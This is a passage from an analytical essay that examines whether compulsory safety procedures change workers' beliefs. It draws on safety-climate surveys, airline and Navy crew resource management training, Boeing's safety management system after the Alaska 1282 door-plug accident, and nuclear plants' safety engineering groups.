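Workers in these three studies reported their own behaviour. *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship* (Cooper and Phillips, 2004) used observations of behaviour instead. A packaging factory with 540 staff had started a programme in which trained employees watched their colleagues for 10 to 20 minutes a day and recorded safe and unsafe actions on a checklist. An action counted as safe only if everyone in the work group was doing it safely. Staff filled in a safety climate survey when the programme began and another a year later.

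At both dates, workers in departments with better climate scores also behaved more safely. Observed behaviour correlated very strongly with scores on the main group of climate questions (0.88 and 0.90). A reader who saw only one of the two surveys might have concluded that raising climate scores and improving behaviour are much the same thing.

Changes in climate scores and behaviour over the year matched much less closely. In the coating department, the share of safe behaviour fell from just under 70% to 52%, while climate scores rose slightly. In the production offices, safe behaviour rose from 78% to 96%, while climate scores hardly changed. Across departments, the correlation between change in climate and change in behaviour was 0.56, which was not statistically significant.

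The two changes may still have been related. With only six departments, a correlation of 0.56 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.94. The factory also replaced actions on the checklists once staff had done them safely for long enough, so the later scores covered partly different, and perhaps harder, behaviour. Cooper and Phillips nevertheless advise companies to work first on unsafe conditions and behaviour rather than on attitudes. That may be sensible, but six departments are weak evidence for it. The safer conclusion is that a rise in climate scores does not prove that people are working more safely, because in at least one department they were working less safely.

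The factory's surveys were anonymous and the response rate fell from 69% to 35%, so nobody can tell how many people answered both times. The US Federal Aviation Administration had the same difficulty at its Logistics Center, a warehouse and repair complex that supplies parts for air traffic control. After poor survey results in 1992, managers there appointed a safety officer, reorganised the safety committee and tried to make training more relevant. *Follow-Up Assessment of the Federal Aviation Administration's Logistics Center Safety Climate* (Behn, Thompson and Hilton, 1999) reports what staff thought three years later.

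| Average on a scale from 1 to 5 | 1992 | 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| Management supports safety | 3.18 | 3.67 |
| Supervisor supports safety | 3.62 | 3.81 |
| Coworkers support safety | 3.67 | 3.60 |

Behn and colleagues could not match individuals between the surveys because of concern for confidentiality, and the centre had taken on about 100 people between the two. But turnover is unlikely to explain the whole rise in the first row. At most 29% of those who answered in 1995 could have joined since the first survey. If everyone else's average had stayed at 3.18, the newcomers would have had to rate management about 4.9 out of 5 on average.

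The third row is more relevant to belief. Staff noticed that managers were paying more attention to safety but did not see their coworkers taking it any more seriously. A climate score can therefore rise because managers have changed, without any change in workers' own attitudes.

### Accidents as a cause of climate

Behaviour could also change beliefs through its results. If a new procedure prevents accidents, staff may decide that their employer takes safety seriously, and if a colleague loses a finger, they may decide the opposite. This possible reverse causation makes it harder to show that a good safety climate prevents accidents, because the accidents may have caused the bad climate.

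Payne, Bergman and colleagues (2010), in *Leading and lagging*, compared how closely staff views of safety tracked past and future incidents at 62 sites of a multinational manufacturer that handles hazardous chemicals. They used 2007 survey answers from 7,728 employees and the company's records of leaks, fires and property damage from the year before and the year after. Sites where staff thought routine housekeeping was good had fewer minor fires and explosions both in the year before the survey (a correlation of −0.40) and in the year after it (−0.44). Payne and colleagues conclude that safety climate is about as good a guide to past incidents as to future ones.

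The results are less consistent than that summary suggests. Payne and colleagues correlated 12 survey questions with 24 counts of incidents, giving 288 correlations. Fifteen were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 14. However, all fifteen were in the expected direction, and fourteen came from only two questions, one on housekeeping and one on whether problems are promptly fixed. Answers to those two questions probably do have a real association with incidents.

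These are also simple correlations that don't adjust for how many incidents a site had before. An untidy plant with old pipes is likely to have fires in both years, and its staff will report that it is untidy in any survey. The same figures would therefore appear even if neither climate nor incidents affected the other.

Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, examined the same question across many workplaces. They found that researchers had often measured climate after the injuries but described the result as the effect of climate on injuries. When they sorted the studies by which measurement came first, the correlation between injuries and a group's later climate was −0.29, and the correlation between climate and later injuries was −0.24. Each figure comes from only about ten sets of results, and the margins of error overlap almost completely, so the data don't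 show which relationship is stronger. An earlier review by Sharon Clarke had found a stronger relationship when climate was measured first, but it mixed individuals' perceptions with group averages.

Some of the apparent effect of injuries on safety climate comes from the questionnaires. Many include questions about how dangerous the job is, and people in dangerous jobs have more injuries however well their employer behaves. Past injuries seemed to predict safety climate scores more strongly in surveys that had more of these questions.

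One part of climate, staff's view of management's commitment to safety, predicted later injuries more strongly (−0.30) than injuries predicted later views of management (−0.22). The difference is again small, but this was the only part of climate reliably linked to later injuries across different workplaces.

Beus and colleagues also separated people's own attitudes to safety from their perceptions of the workplace. Among individuals, past injuries correlated at −0.16 with perceptions of climate and only −0.09 with personal safety attitudes. Accidents seem more closely related to what people think of their employer than to how much they value safety. A procedure that cuts injuries might therefore raise an organisation's climate scores without persuading anyone that the procedure is worth doing.

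## Airline crews and compulsory teamwork training

Most of the workers in those surveys were following existing rules. Airlines, by contrast, required all their pilots to take a new course in crew resource management (CRM), which teaches crews to communicate clearly, share decisions and speak up about mistakes. Psychologists surveyed thousands of pilots just before and after the course, and surveyed some airlines again years later.

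A pilot can attend a compulsory course for several days, however, and then fly exactly as before. If pilots think better of teamwork at the end of the course, the teaching has persuaded them before they have done anything differently in the cockpit, so their answers can't show whether carrying out a required procedure changes what people believe. Pilots faced a mandated procedure comparable to the surgical pause only where an airline wrote the recommended behaviour into its checklists.

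### Why crews had to learn teamwork

In December 1978 a United Airlines jet crashed at Portland, Oregon. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) recounts that investigators blamed the crash partly on the captain's failure to accept input from junior crew members and the flight engineer's lack of assertiveness. In 1979 NASA held a workshop on research that traced the human errors behind most air crashes to poor communication, decision-making and leadership. Many of the airlines that attended left committed to new training.

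United Airlines began the first full American teamwork training programme in 1981. According to the trade magazine Pro Pilot, all United pilots had to attend for nearly a week, and they spent most of that time acting out problems in imaginary cockpits.

Regulation came much later, when the FAA's *Air Carrier and Commercial Operator Training Programs* (1995) made CRM training compulsory for large airlines and many commuter airlines. One reason was a Northwest Airlines crash in 1987 that killed 156 people. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, implied that adequate CRM training might have prevented it. Each pilot on that flight had last received CRM training in a general three-and-a-half-hour classroom session. Airlines had until March 1998 to train their pilots and until March 1999 to train flight attendants and dispatchers. After those dates, they could not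 use anyone in these jobs who had not completed an approved course. FAA (2011) extended the requirement to smaller operators after reviewing 268 accidents.

The FAA had proposed a minimum number of training hours but dropped this after several airlines and trade bodies objected. It decided instead to judge each course by how well its design served its stated objectives. The rule therefore governs what airlines teach but does not specify what a pilot must do in the cockpit.

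By 1995 the larger airlines had already adopted crew resource management (CRM). Most of the before-and-after attitude data date from the late 1980s, so they show how pilots reacted to an order from their employer or the armed forces, not from the regulator. The federal rule made the most difference to smaller airlines that had not adopted CRM voluntarily. Those airlines may have been less committed to safety beforehand, and the big surveys include little data on them.

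### From "charm school" to error management

Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm divide the history of crew resource management (CRM) into five generations. United Airlines based its first course on a seminar for corporate managers, in which participants diagnosed their own management style. Courses of this kind tried to correct personal failings, such as bossiness in captains and timidity in juniors, but did not define good behaviour in the cockpit. Many used games that had nothing to do with flying. In one, "Lost on the Moon", pilots ranked supplies by importance. Most pilots accepted the training, but some dismissed it as "charm school" or as an attempt to manipulate their personalities.

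From about 1986, airlines such as Delta taught more specific skills: how to brief a crew, keep track of the situation and break a chain of errors. Pilots generally liked these courses better but still complained about jargon such as "synergy". In the early 1990s, airlines added lessons on cockpit automation and extended the training to flight attendants, dispatchers and maintenance staff. Helmreich and colleagues think this may have diluted the original focus on reducing errors.

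CRM moved closer to a mandated procedure from 1990, when the FAA began a voluntary scheme that let airlines design their own training if they gave every crew CRM instruction and practice on full simulated flights. Several airlines then added specific CRM behaviours to their checklists so that crews would carry out the basics even in unusual situations.

The fifth generation, in the late 1990s, presented CRM as a way to manage errors. For example, a pilot might enter the wrong waypoint in the flight computer, which could steer the aircraft into a hillside. A careful briefing makes the slip less likely, a colleague who checks the entry can catch it, and a crew that monitors its position can still turn away in time. The course taught that everyone makes mistakes, and airlines were supposed to stop punishing honest ones. Helmreich and colleagues hoped that even pilots who had rejected earlier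 courses would find this purpose hard to dispute. They were promoting the approach themselves, and in 1999 they had no results showing that it worked better.

### What the questionnaires showed

Robert Helmreich, a psychologist at the University of Texas, developed the Cockpit Management Attitudes Questionnaire (CMAQ) in the early 1980s. Its 25 items cover communication and coordination, command responsibility (for example, whether junior crew members may question the captain), and whether people recognise how stress affects their own performance. A pilot who claims to make decisions as well in an emergency as on a routine flight would score badly on the stress items.

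*How Effective is Cockpit Resource Management Training?* (Helmreich, Chidester and colleagues, 1990) reports a close match between these attitudes and behaviour. Specially trained check airmen, the senior pilots who assess their colleagues, separately rated crew members as effective or ineffective cockpit managers. The attitude questionnaire (CMAQ) correctly classified more than 90% of those crew members. This is a good reason to take the CMAQ seriously, but it does not show whether the attitudes or the behaviour came first.

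Pilots filled in the questionnaire immediately before and after the course, using secret code numbers so that researchers could match each person's answers without identifying them. On average, attitudes improved in all three areas. The same pilots answered both times, so turnover cannot explain the improvement, and because they were anonymous, they had little reason to fake agreement.

Helmreich and colleagues call the changes highly significant. But their samples included 1,371 people at one airline and 882 in the US Air Force's transport command, and in groups that large even a small change would be statistically significant. Pilots who had just spent days hearing the recommended answers could also repeat them without having changed their minds. Helmreich and colleagues warned that the change might not last.

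### The pilots who boomeranged

A minority came out of the course with worse attitudes than they had brought to it:

| Share whose attitudes moved the wrong way | Airline (1,371 people) | US Air Force (882 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Communication and coordination | 2.8% | 10.9% |
| Command responsibility | 2.6% | 13.9% |
| Effects of stress | 14.9% | 16.8% |

Some of these people had probably not changed their minds. The CMAQ's scales are imprecise, so some respondents will score lower the second time by chance. O’Connor, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of the crew resource management programme*, note reliability scores between 0.47 and 0.67, when researchers usually want at least 0.7. But chance is unlikely to explain why a fall in command responsibility scores was five times as common in the Air Force as at the airline. The people who boomeranged also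 rated the course as less useful than others did and were less likely to say that it would change how they worked.

The rows in the table can't be added up, because one person may appear in several of them. Someone can also get worse on one scale and better on the other two. *The impact of initial and recurrent cockpit resource management training on attitudes* (Irwin, 1991) therefore combined the scales into a single score for each person's overall change.

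Personality seems to explain part of the effect. Helmreich and colleagues used personality tests to sort crew members into three groups. One group was ambitious and sensitive to others. The two less promising groups both scored low on sensitivity to others, and people in one were arrogant or hostile while people in the other had little motivation. In the Air Force sample, the average attitude to command responsibility got worse in one of these two groups, and the boomerangs were concentrated in that group.

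Helmreich and colleagues suggest that these people felt threatened by a course that stressed skills they lacked, and they compare the response to reactance. If compulsion caused the resentment, volunteers should react this way less often than people whose employer sent them. But if the course felt like a criticism, volunteers with the same personality might react just as badly. The surveys did not compare volunteers with people who were required to attend, so the results can't separate these explanations.

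The mood of a class may also affect how its members rate the training. At one airline, 1,497 people attended the same seminar in 63 sessions, and some classes rated it much more highly than others even when the instructors were the same. Helmreich and colleagues guessed that each class developed its own dynamics, but had not yet studied this. A year later, in *Outcomes of crew resource management training*, Helmreich and Wilhelm (1991) described both personality and group dynamics as critical to how people reacted. If that is right, one loud sceptic could affect the scores of twenty colleagues, so researchers should not treat those scores as independent.

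*Building a Team* (Dibble, 2024) offers another explanation for boomerangs. Dibble, a consultant, analysed personality tests from more than 350 people in business aviation and found that over a quarter tended to become openly oppositional when someone they saw as an outsider gave them instructions. That would give airlines a reason to use respected pilots as instructors. But the tests did not measure anyone's attitudes before and after a course, so the link to boomerangs is only a plausible guess.

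Employers also differed. In *Culture, Error, and Crew Resource Management*, Helmreich, Wilhelm and colleagues found that 68% of pilots at one airline thought managers would act on their safety suggestions, compared with 19% at another. They expect pilots to accept CRM more readily where the organisation's culture is strong and positive. But pilots can apparently think well of a compulsory safety course even when they distrust their employer. At one organisation in the earlier research, many people wrote hostile comments about management but still rated the course about as highly as people did elsewhere.

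### Whether crews behaved differently

*Airline Pilots' Perceptions of and Experiences in Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training* notes that most evaluations looked only at trainees' reactions to the course. Fewer researchers have observed how crews behave after training. Clothier, in *Cockpit Resource Management*, compared observations of airline crews before and after the training and found that they worked together more effectively afterwards. Observers on ordinary flights, where the pilots' jobs were not at stake, also saw improvements at airlines whose training included simulated flights and regular refreshers.

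At one organisation, however, crews who had taken CRM training received significantly lower ratings than crews who had not. That organisation had given its check airmen no guidance on assessing teamwork, and many of its simulator instructors seemed to disagree with what the course taught. Some of the ratings are also crude. At an organisation that had trained its evaluators less systematically, a third of them used only two different scores.

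In a 2008 meta-analysis, O'Connor and others combined the results of earlier studies of CRM training in several high-risk industries. They and other reviewers concluded that the training improved attitudes, knowledge and behaviour, but found too little evidence to say whether it made organisations safer.

Earlier studies in the US Navy suggest that behaviour may change more readily than belief. O'Connor and colleagues report that all five studies that measured behaviour found better teamwork immediately after the training. Five studies compared the attitudes of trained and untrained aviators, and found that attitudes generally improved, but not significantly. However, the Navy studies averaged only about 49 participants, too few to detect a modest change in attitude. The aviators may also have been demonstrating what an instructor had just taught them, and might not do the same on an ordinary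 flight months later.

### Attitudes and accidents in the US Navy

The Navy has required crew resource management (CRM) training since the late 1980s. Every aviator must have classroom instruction and an assessed flight, real or simulated, once a year. O'Connor and colleagues evaluated the mature programme using a safety survey that squadrons have to complete. Between 2000 and 2008, the survey collected 51,570 responses to the statement "My command's CRM program is helping to improve mission performance and safety." About 83% agreed.

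That figure is less impressive than it looks, because respondents agreed with statements across the whole survey about 85% of the time. The statement is also about whether the squadron's programme works, not whether the respondent values teamwork.

A separate questionnaire, based on the CMAQ, measured the attitudes of 526 naval aviators after two decades of compulsory training. They strongly favoured open communication and thought juniors should speak up, and senior officers held much the same views as junior ones. But many accepted the training's lesson about stress only for other people. They thought that they personally performed as well in an emergency as in normal flight, while recognising that others did not.

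O'Connor and colleagues then examined 238 serious fighter and helicopter accidents between 1997 and 2007. Each had killed or permanently and totally disabled someone, destroyed the aircraft, or caused more than a million dollars in damage. Investigators attributed 69% of them at least partly to a CRM failure, compared with 56% in an earlier study covering 1990 to 1996. To test whether the accident rate had changed, the researchers used 10,000 simulations to estimate how much the yearly totals would vary by chance if the underlying rate stayed the same. The real totals did not vary significantly more than the simulated ones.

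This doesn't show that the training failed. Everyone in the Navy had been taking it since before 1997, so even if it had halved the accident rate in 1990, the rate could still have been flat throughout the period studied. Fighters had about 13 serious accidents a year and helicopters about nine, so even a substantial improvement could be hard to distinguish from chance. New aircraft and two wars also changed how people flew and trained. The rise from 56% to 69% isn't good evidence of failure either, because investigators who have learned to look for poor teamwork may find it more often. The Navy evaluation shows that favourable attitudes can exist without any demonstrated gain in safety. Whether the training created those attitudes remains unclear, because the evaluation had no untrained group and no measurements from before the training began.

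### Three years in airline maintenance

*The Effects of Crew Resource Management (CRM) Training in Airline Maintenance* (Taylor and Robertson, 1995) comes closer to showing the order of change. Between June 1991 and March 1994, a large American airline put 2,199 maintenance managers, engineers and other staff through a CRM course. They answered a version of the CMAQ just before and just after the course, and by post two, six and twelve months later. The questionnaire also included questions about sharing goals with colleagues, which the course did not cover, to check that people were not just becoming more positive about everything.

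By the end of the course, staff were more willing to share decisions, valued communication more and were more aware of the effects of stress. They had not yet returned to work, so these three attitudes changed before their working practices could. The improvements were still there a year later. Answers about sharing goals did not change significantly.

The results were different for assertiveness, which was measured with questions about whether team members should avoid disagreeing with others or criticising colleagues' methods. Answers hardly changed during the course, but two months later staff were significantly more willing to voice disagreement, and they remained so at six and twelve months.

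This looks like a case of behaviour changing before belief. Staff may have tried speaking up at work, found that nothing terrible happened, and only then come to approve of it. That is plausible because a classroom can't show people how their own boss will react to criticism. But nobody recorded whether staff spoke up more before their attitudes changed, so they may just have needed time to think. The response rate also fell from 93% at the end of the course to 37% two months later, so the people who replied may have been mainly enthusiasts. In that case, though, their other three attitudes would probably have risen too, and those stayed about the same.

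Staff also described how they were using the training. At two months many wrote about being better listeners, and by twelve months more wrote about dealing better with other people. This suggests that staff used the training more actively after their attitudes had improved. The evidence is weak, because staff were reporting on their own behaviour and the number who did so fell from 714 to 355.

Taylor and Robertson also compared attitudes with each work unit's performance, month by month. The table shows how often units performed significantly better if their staff were keener on sharing decisions two months after the course.

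| Share of months with a significant link | Before the training began | After it began |
|---|---|---|
| On-time departures | 75% | 52% |
| Planned maintenance finished on time | 65% | 78% |
| Fewer injuries to staff | 20% | 32% |
| Less damage to aircraft on the ground | 40% | 29% |

Taylor and Robertson credit the training with improving performance, but the first column makes that hard to accept, because the course cannot have caused good results in the months before it existed. A more likely explanation is that well-run units had both punctual aircraft and staff receptive to the course. Good performance might also have made managers more relaxed about sharing decisions. The correlations are compatible with either explanation, and the study had no untrained airline for comparison.

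### Better courses or growing habit

Acceptance of CRM rose between the early seminars and the later courses, but the content improved while pilots were getting used to the idea. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm give no figures that would separate the two effects. Surveys at airlines that kept repeating the training offer a partial test, because attitudes there should have held steady or kept improving if familiarity alone explained the rise.

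At two major American airlines, pilots' attitudes improved after the first course. But by 1994, several years later, acceptance of the basic ideas had fallen, even though pilots had been taking refresher courses. Irwin also found that pilots' attitudes declined over time. Part of the fall may not be a real change of mind, since scores taken at the end of a persuasive course are probably too high, and the airlines will have hired new pilots in the meantime. Still, years of compulsory refreshers did not make pilots steadily more convinced.

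The Navy's fighter crews provide better evidence that the content of the training matters. In the early 2000s, after more than a decade of compulsory training, they were clearly less positive about CRM than the crews of helicopters and large aircraft. In 2000 the Navy began tailoring the course to fighter crews, many of whom fly alone and had less obvious use for teamwork training. From 2003 their opinions were close to those of the other crews.

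O'Connor and colleagues credit the new course, and the timing supports them. But the survey did not follow individuals, so turnover may also have contributed. The change was greatest among senior officers. Many of those serving in 2000 had learned to fly before CRM existed, and by 2008 younger officers who had taken it since flight school would have replaced a good number of them.

Practising a behaviour on every flight might change crews' attitudes more, through habit, than attending a class once a year. Airlines that wrote crew resource management (CRM) into their checklists could have tested this by measuring attitudes before and after the change, but Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm report no such comparison. They feared that making the behaviour compulsory might obscure its purpose, which was to prevent errors. When they asked crews what CRM was, a typical answer was that it was training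 to help them work together better, with no mention of errors. The researchers still supported putting CRM into procedures, which they thought could help make it part of the culture.

Some pilots object to using checklists at all. One told a CRM seminar that "Checklists are for the lame and weak." Forrest (2018) complains in *What Happened to Crew Resource Management?* that CRM has become a box to tick within a larger training syllabus. That is one writer's opinion, but regulators do face the risk that an airline will satisfy a training requirement for years while its pilots forget what the training was for.

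## Boeing's safety management system

Under a safety management system (SMS), a whole organisation has to work out what could go wrong and show that it is dealing with it. Aviation regulators divide an SMS into four parts. Safety policy is a commitment signed by senior managers, with goals and procedures for meeting them. Safety risk management means identifying hazards, judging how serious they are and choosing controls. Safety assurance means checking that the controls work. Safety promotion covers training and communication with staff. In an aircraft factory, for example, someone might report that mechanics keep removing parts without recording it. A team would work out what that could lead to and perhaps add an inspection. Someone would then count unrecorded removals over the following months, and managers would explain the change to the mechanics.

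The FAA expects an SMS to change beliefs too. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing quotes the agency's statement that the system's requirements "will enhance the safety attitudes of an organization". The panel's report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, also relies on the work of James Reason, a leading scholar of safety culture. Reason thought that behaviour changes before beliefs do. In his view, a safety culture grows gradually out of practical measures that succeed, and the conversions people undergo after a bad accident are often short-lived.

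### How voluntary the system was

In 2009 the FAA asked manufacturers about a possible requirement to have a safety management system (SMS). Boeing replied that it embraced the principles of SMS but expected only small benefits to its own safety, because it considered its existing safety data systems mature. It hoped companies would adopt SMS voluntarily, and worried most that new rules would disrupt what already worked.

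Six years later Boeing promised to introduce an SMS as part of a settlement with the FAA, which had alleged quality and certification lapses in 13 investigative reports. After two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, the company announced it would extend the system to the whole business. The FAA accepted the SMS for Boeing's commercial aircraft in December 2020, and it began operating in June 2021.

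Officials called the system voluntary because no regulation yet required manufacturers to have one, although the settlement required Boeing to. As a result, the FAA did not carry out surveillance of the system, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explains in *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025). None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed had been trained to oversee such a system. With so little outside checking to sustain compliance in Kelman's sense, the system depended heavily on Boeing's managers believing in it.

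In 2020 Congress told the FAA to require manufacturers to have safety management systems. The FAA published the final rule in April 2024 and gave most manufacturers, including Boeing, until May 2027 to comply. Congress also wanted each company to adopt a code of ethics making clear that safety is its highest priority, which comes close to requiring a belief. Boeing's own policy called safety "our top priority" until August 2023, when the company changed the wording to "safety is our foundation".

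### What the expert panel found

The same 2020 law created the expert panel, whose members included specialists from NASA. Between March 2023 and February 2024, the panel studied more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and seven surveys by the company and two unions. It also held over 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA employees, each lasting at least an hour.

The FAA's expert panel found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company on safety culture. The evidence it gathered did not show the commitment to safety that Boeing described. Many employees could not show that they knew what the SMS was for or how it worked, although Boeing had required all employees to take SMS training in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Boeing counted how many people completed the training but did not measure what they learned. Its manuals followed the regulators' requirements closely but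 did little to explain what the system meant for ordinary employees. When Boeing revised the main manual, it described the changes only as "Major Rewrite".

People in every kind of job doubted that the SMS would last, which is understandable because most of them had so far experienced it mainly as a yearly course. Like the airlines' crew resource management classes, the course did not necessarily lead them to behave in new ways that could then change their beliefs.

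The panel also found reasons for employees to keep quiet about safety problems. A manager who decided an employee's pay and promotion might also have to investigate that employee's safety report. Boeing had opened an online reporting channel called Speak Up in 2019, but employees doubted that it was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers. Employees who filed reports did not always learn the outcome. Executives had weak financial reasons to care about safety, because product safety made up about 4% of their annual bonus for 2022.

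These findings are hard to quantify because the panel used mainly qualitative methods and usually wrote of "many" or "some" employees instead of giving percentages. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, and some panel members felt that staff treated the interviews as an audit, so employees may have held back criticism. There was no comparable study from before 2021, so the panel could not tell whether the SMS had narrowed the gap between managers and staff.

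The FAA announced in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations. Boeing says in its *2025 Chief Aerospace Safety Officer Report* (2025) that every action it planned in response is complete or substantially under way. These actions include new training for managers and a rule that Speak Up reports no longer go to the direct manager of the person who made them.

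### The missing removal record

On 5 January 2024, seven weeks before the panel reported, a door plug (a cover for an unused exit) blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737-9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. Eight people had minor injuries. The NTSB found that the aircraft had left Boeing's factory without the four bolts that stop the plug from sliding upwards.

Boeing staff had opened the plug in September 2023 so that contractors could replace faulty rivets. Boeing's instructions required them to first create a removal record, which lists the steps for putting everything back and prompts an inspection. A senior manager had noted this requirement the evening before. Nobody created the record, so nobody inspected the plug after workers closed it.

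The NTSB never established who opened the plug, and its evidence suggests confusion at least as strongly as a belief among staff that the paperwork was pointless. The instruction ran to more than 50 pages and listed more exceptions than cases that required a record. None of the door team on duty that morning had ever opened a plug of this kind. Boeing had substantively revised the instruction 11 times in ten years, and between 2020 and 2023 it issued 12 alerts about it to staff.

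Some employees clearly cared about the procedure. Between January 2019 and April 2024 they filed 35 Speak Up reports about it, though some of these may have come after the accident. Boeing began a formal risk assessment of removals in June 2023, three months before the plug was opened, but had not finished it when the accident happened. In this case, the SMS worked better at collecting staff concerns than at getting the company to act in time.

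After the accident, the NTSB interviewed 15 production workers, inspectors, front-line managers and contractors about safety management. None of them could explain what an SMS was or what Boeing's safety policy required, and most took "safety culture" to mean preventing injuries at work. But Boeing did not plan to integrate the system fully into production until 2025, so it had barely reached these people. Not knowing the term is also weak evidence of what they believed about safety, because a mechanic can care about missing bolts without having heard of an SMS. Most of the production staff interviewed were comfortable taking concerns to their managers, though a few feared reprisals.

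The NTSB planned to survey Boeing's staff about safety culture in October 2024, but the machinists' union went on strike two weeks before the survey was due to start. By December the NTSB judged that the answers would no longer reflect conditions at the factory in September 2023, so it dropped the survey. It concluded that it could not assess Boeing's safety culture.

Several of Boeing's remedies would work regardless of what staff believe. Only people who have completed extra training can now start a removal record in the computer system. According to Boeing's *2026 Global Sustainability Report* (2026), the company has halved the length of the instruction and introduced random audits of removals. It has also been developing a design that prevents workers from fitting the cabin wall over the plug unless extra safety catches are engaged.

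### Surveys of staff who act for the FAA

The longest series of survey figures covers roughly 1,000 Boeing employees who approve designs and inspect work on the FAA's behalf. They are supposed to do this independently of Boeing, and the surveys asked whether they had experienced interference.

| Year of survey | Share who perceived interference |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 40.1% |
| 2022 | 13.9% |
| 2023 | 12.1% |
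| 2024 | 8.9% |

The first drop is the largest but also the least reliable, because Boeing ran the 2019 survey itself and an outside researcher ran the one in 2022. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* advises caution in comparing them. In the FAA's own 2021 survey, about a third of respondents raised concerns about independence, but this adds little because the survey covered only 32 people, according to MarketBeat.

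The fall from 13.9% to 8.9% is better evidence. About 700 people answered in 2022 and about 600 in 2024, so chance alone probably does not explain it. Boeing had also moved these employees under separate engineering managers, which gave them a practical reason to feel freer. But about three in ten people did not answer in each year, and they may have included those most afraid of retaliation.

Turnover could also have contributed. Eugene Soltes, the Harvard professor who ran the 2022 survey, told The Spokesman-Review that people who saw interference as a problem mostly cited past examples. He took this as a sign of "lingering doubt" among veteran engineers. The expert panel noted that experienced staff were leaving. If the doubters retire, the figures will improve without anyone changing their mind, as in the hypothetical surgical department.

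Fear of retaliation has fallen too, from 37.1% in 2019 to 24.1% in 2022. Soltes thought the typical figure for large multinationals was about 20%. Even if these improvements are entirely real, they show that staff think their managers are behaving better, not that staff have come to value the SMS.

### What more reports mean

The number of Speak Up reports at Boeing rose by 220% from 2023 to 2024. Boeing says that reporting nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025 and that this reflects growing trust in the process. Julie Brightwell, the 737's chief project engineer, said the increase meant colleagues were more comfortable raising issues.

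The accident itself could also explain the increase in reports. AirInsight's *The Daily Boeing* (2024) asked whether the early increase showed a change of culture or just a burst of concerns after the door plug blew out. Boeing's 2024 announcement, republished by Atlas Network, put reports in early 2024 at more than six times their level a year before. For 2024 as a whole they were 3.2 times the 2023 total, so the initial surge had probably faded by the end of the year. But the total rose further in 2025, when reports should have kept falling if shock were the only cause.

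By then Boeing had changed Speak Up so that people who file a report can follow its progress on a private dashboard, and someone other than their own manager handles it. These changes address the complaints the panel heard, and they could reduce fear without changing anyone's opinion of safety procedures. They could also increase the number of reports without any new concerns, if employees now use Speak Up to report what they used to tell their manager.

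Reporting has also become less voluntary. In 2024 Boeing gave nearly 160,000 employees compulsory training on identifying and reporting hazards. Managers now consider "Speak up", one of Boeing's official behaviours, when they rate performance, and those ratings affect pay. Raising a concern usually counts as safety participation, but at Boeing it is now partly safety compliance, so it is weaker evidence of what employees believe.

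The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. Boeing's 2025 safety report gives the percentage change in Speak Up reports but not the number. Boeing does publish the number of contacts to its separate ethics line, which was 6,865 in the year to October 2025. If fear were falling, a smaller share of those who report should do so anonymously. Boeing tracks that share for ethics cases on an internal dashboard, and publishing the same figure for Speak Up would be a simple way to test this.

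### Pride in the company

Boeing surveyed its whole workforce in February 2025 and again in November. Airways reported that in the first survey, only 42% had confidence in senior leaders, and staff said it was hard to raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

| Share of employees who | February 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Are proud to work at Boeing | 67% | 79% |
| Feel engaged | 68% | 76% |
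| Feel their contributions are valued | 61% | 68% |

Boeing's *Employee pride rebounds with more work to do* (2026) reports improvement on every repeated question, but also that staff still want more visible leaders and better cooperation between teams. The first survey took place three months after a seven-week strike, when morale was probably unusually low, so some recovery was likely whatever Boeing did about safety. Pride is also a poor measure of safety attitudes. FLYING's *Boeing Attempts to Shift Culture After Employee Survey Shows Morale Issues* (2025) reports that 91% of employees in a 2013 survey were proud to work at Boeing. The repeated revisions to the removal instruction began that same year.

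Boeing now monitors safety and production with six main indicators, which cover areas such as staff proficiency, rework and parts shortages. None measures what employees believe. The NTSB has recommended that the FAA convene an independent panel to review safety culture in Boeing's commercial aircraft division. Such a panel could survey the same production workers before and after the SMS becomes compulsory in May 2027 to see whether an FAA-enforced requirement changes their beliefs.

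## Nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

The FAA's rule will apply to most aircraft manufacturers, which leaves few to compare with Boeing. American nuclear regulators unintentionally created a better comparison in 1980. They required newly licensed power plants, but not older ones, to employ a group of independent safety engineers. Some older plants chose to set up almost the same kind of group.

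### Five engineers outside the chain of command

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, partly melted down. Investigators blamed the accident in part on a failure to learn from similar events at other plants. American plants had about 90 unsafe events in 1970 and more than 3,000 a year by the late 1970s, but the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had not required them to employ full-time safety review staff.

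In September 1980, the NRC told newly licensed plants to set up an independent safety engineering group. According to the NRC's *Standard Review Plan, 13.4 Operational Review* (1981), the group had to have at least five full-time engineers. They were based at the plant but reported to a senior technical manager elsewhere in the company who was not responsible for producing power. They had to study events at their own plant and others, check that operators and maintenance crews worked correctly, and send management a summary at least once a month. A plant could use a different arrangement if the NRC found it acceptable.

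The NRC could make a plant hire five engineers, but the requirement did not oblige managers to follow their advice. *Administrative Controls*, one plant's written version of the requirement, gives the engineers authority only to make "detailed recommendations" about matters such as procedures and equipment. Whether managers took the advice is therefore a better clue to what they thought of the group than whether they set it up.

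### How Marcus sorted the plants

The management researcher Alfred Marcus (1988), in *Implementing Externally Induced Innovations*, studied how plants responded. He and a team of analysts compared the written safety rules of 24 of the 72 plants licensed in the United States at the end of 1981 with the NRC's model text. They then visited 13 plants: the six licensed since the accident and seven older ones. Between February and September 1982, they held 80 interviews with safety review staff, asking why each review group existed, how it worked and what effect it had.

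The team called a plant rule-bound if it followed the NRC's text and did little more, and autonomous if it adapted the text or went beyond it. At least three researchers took part in the coding, and Marcus showed the results to NRC officials and the interviewed staff, who agreed with them.
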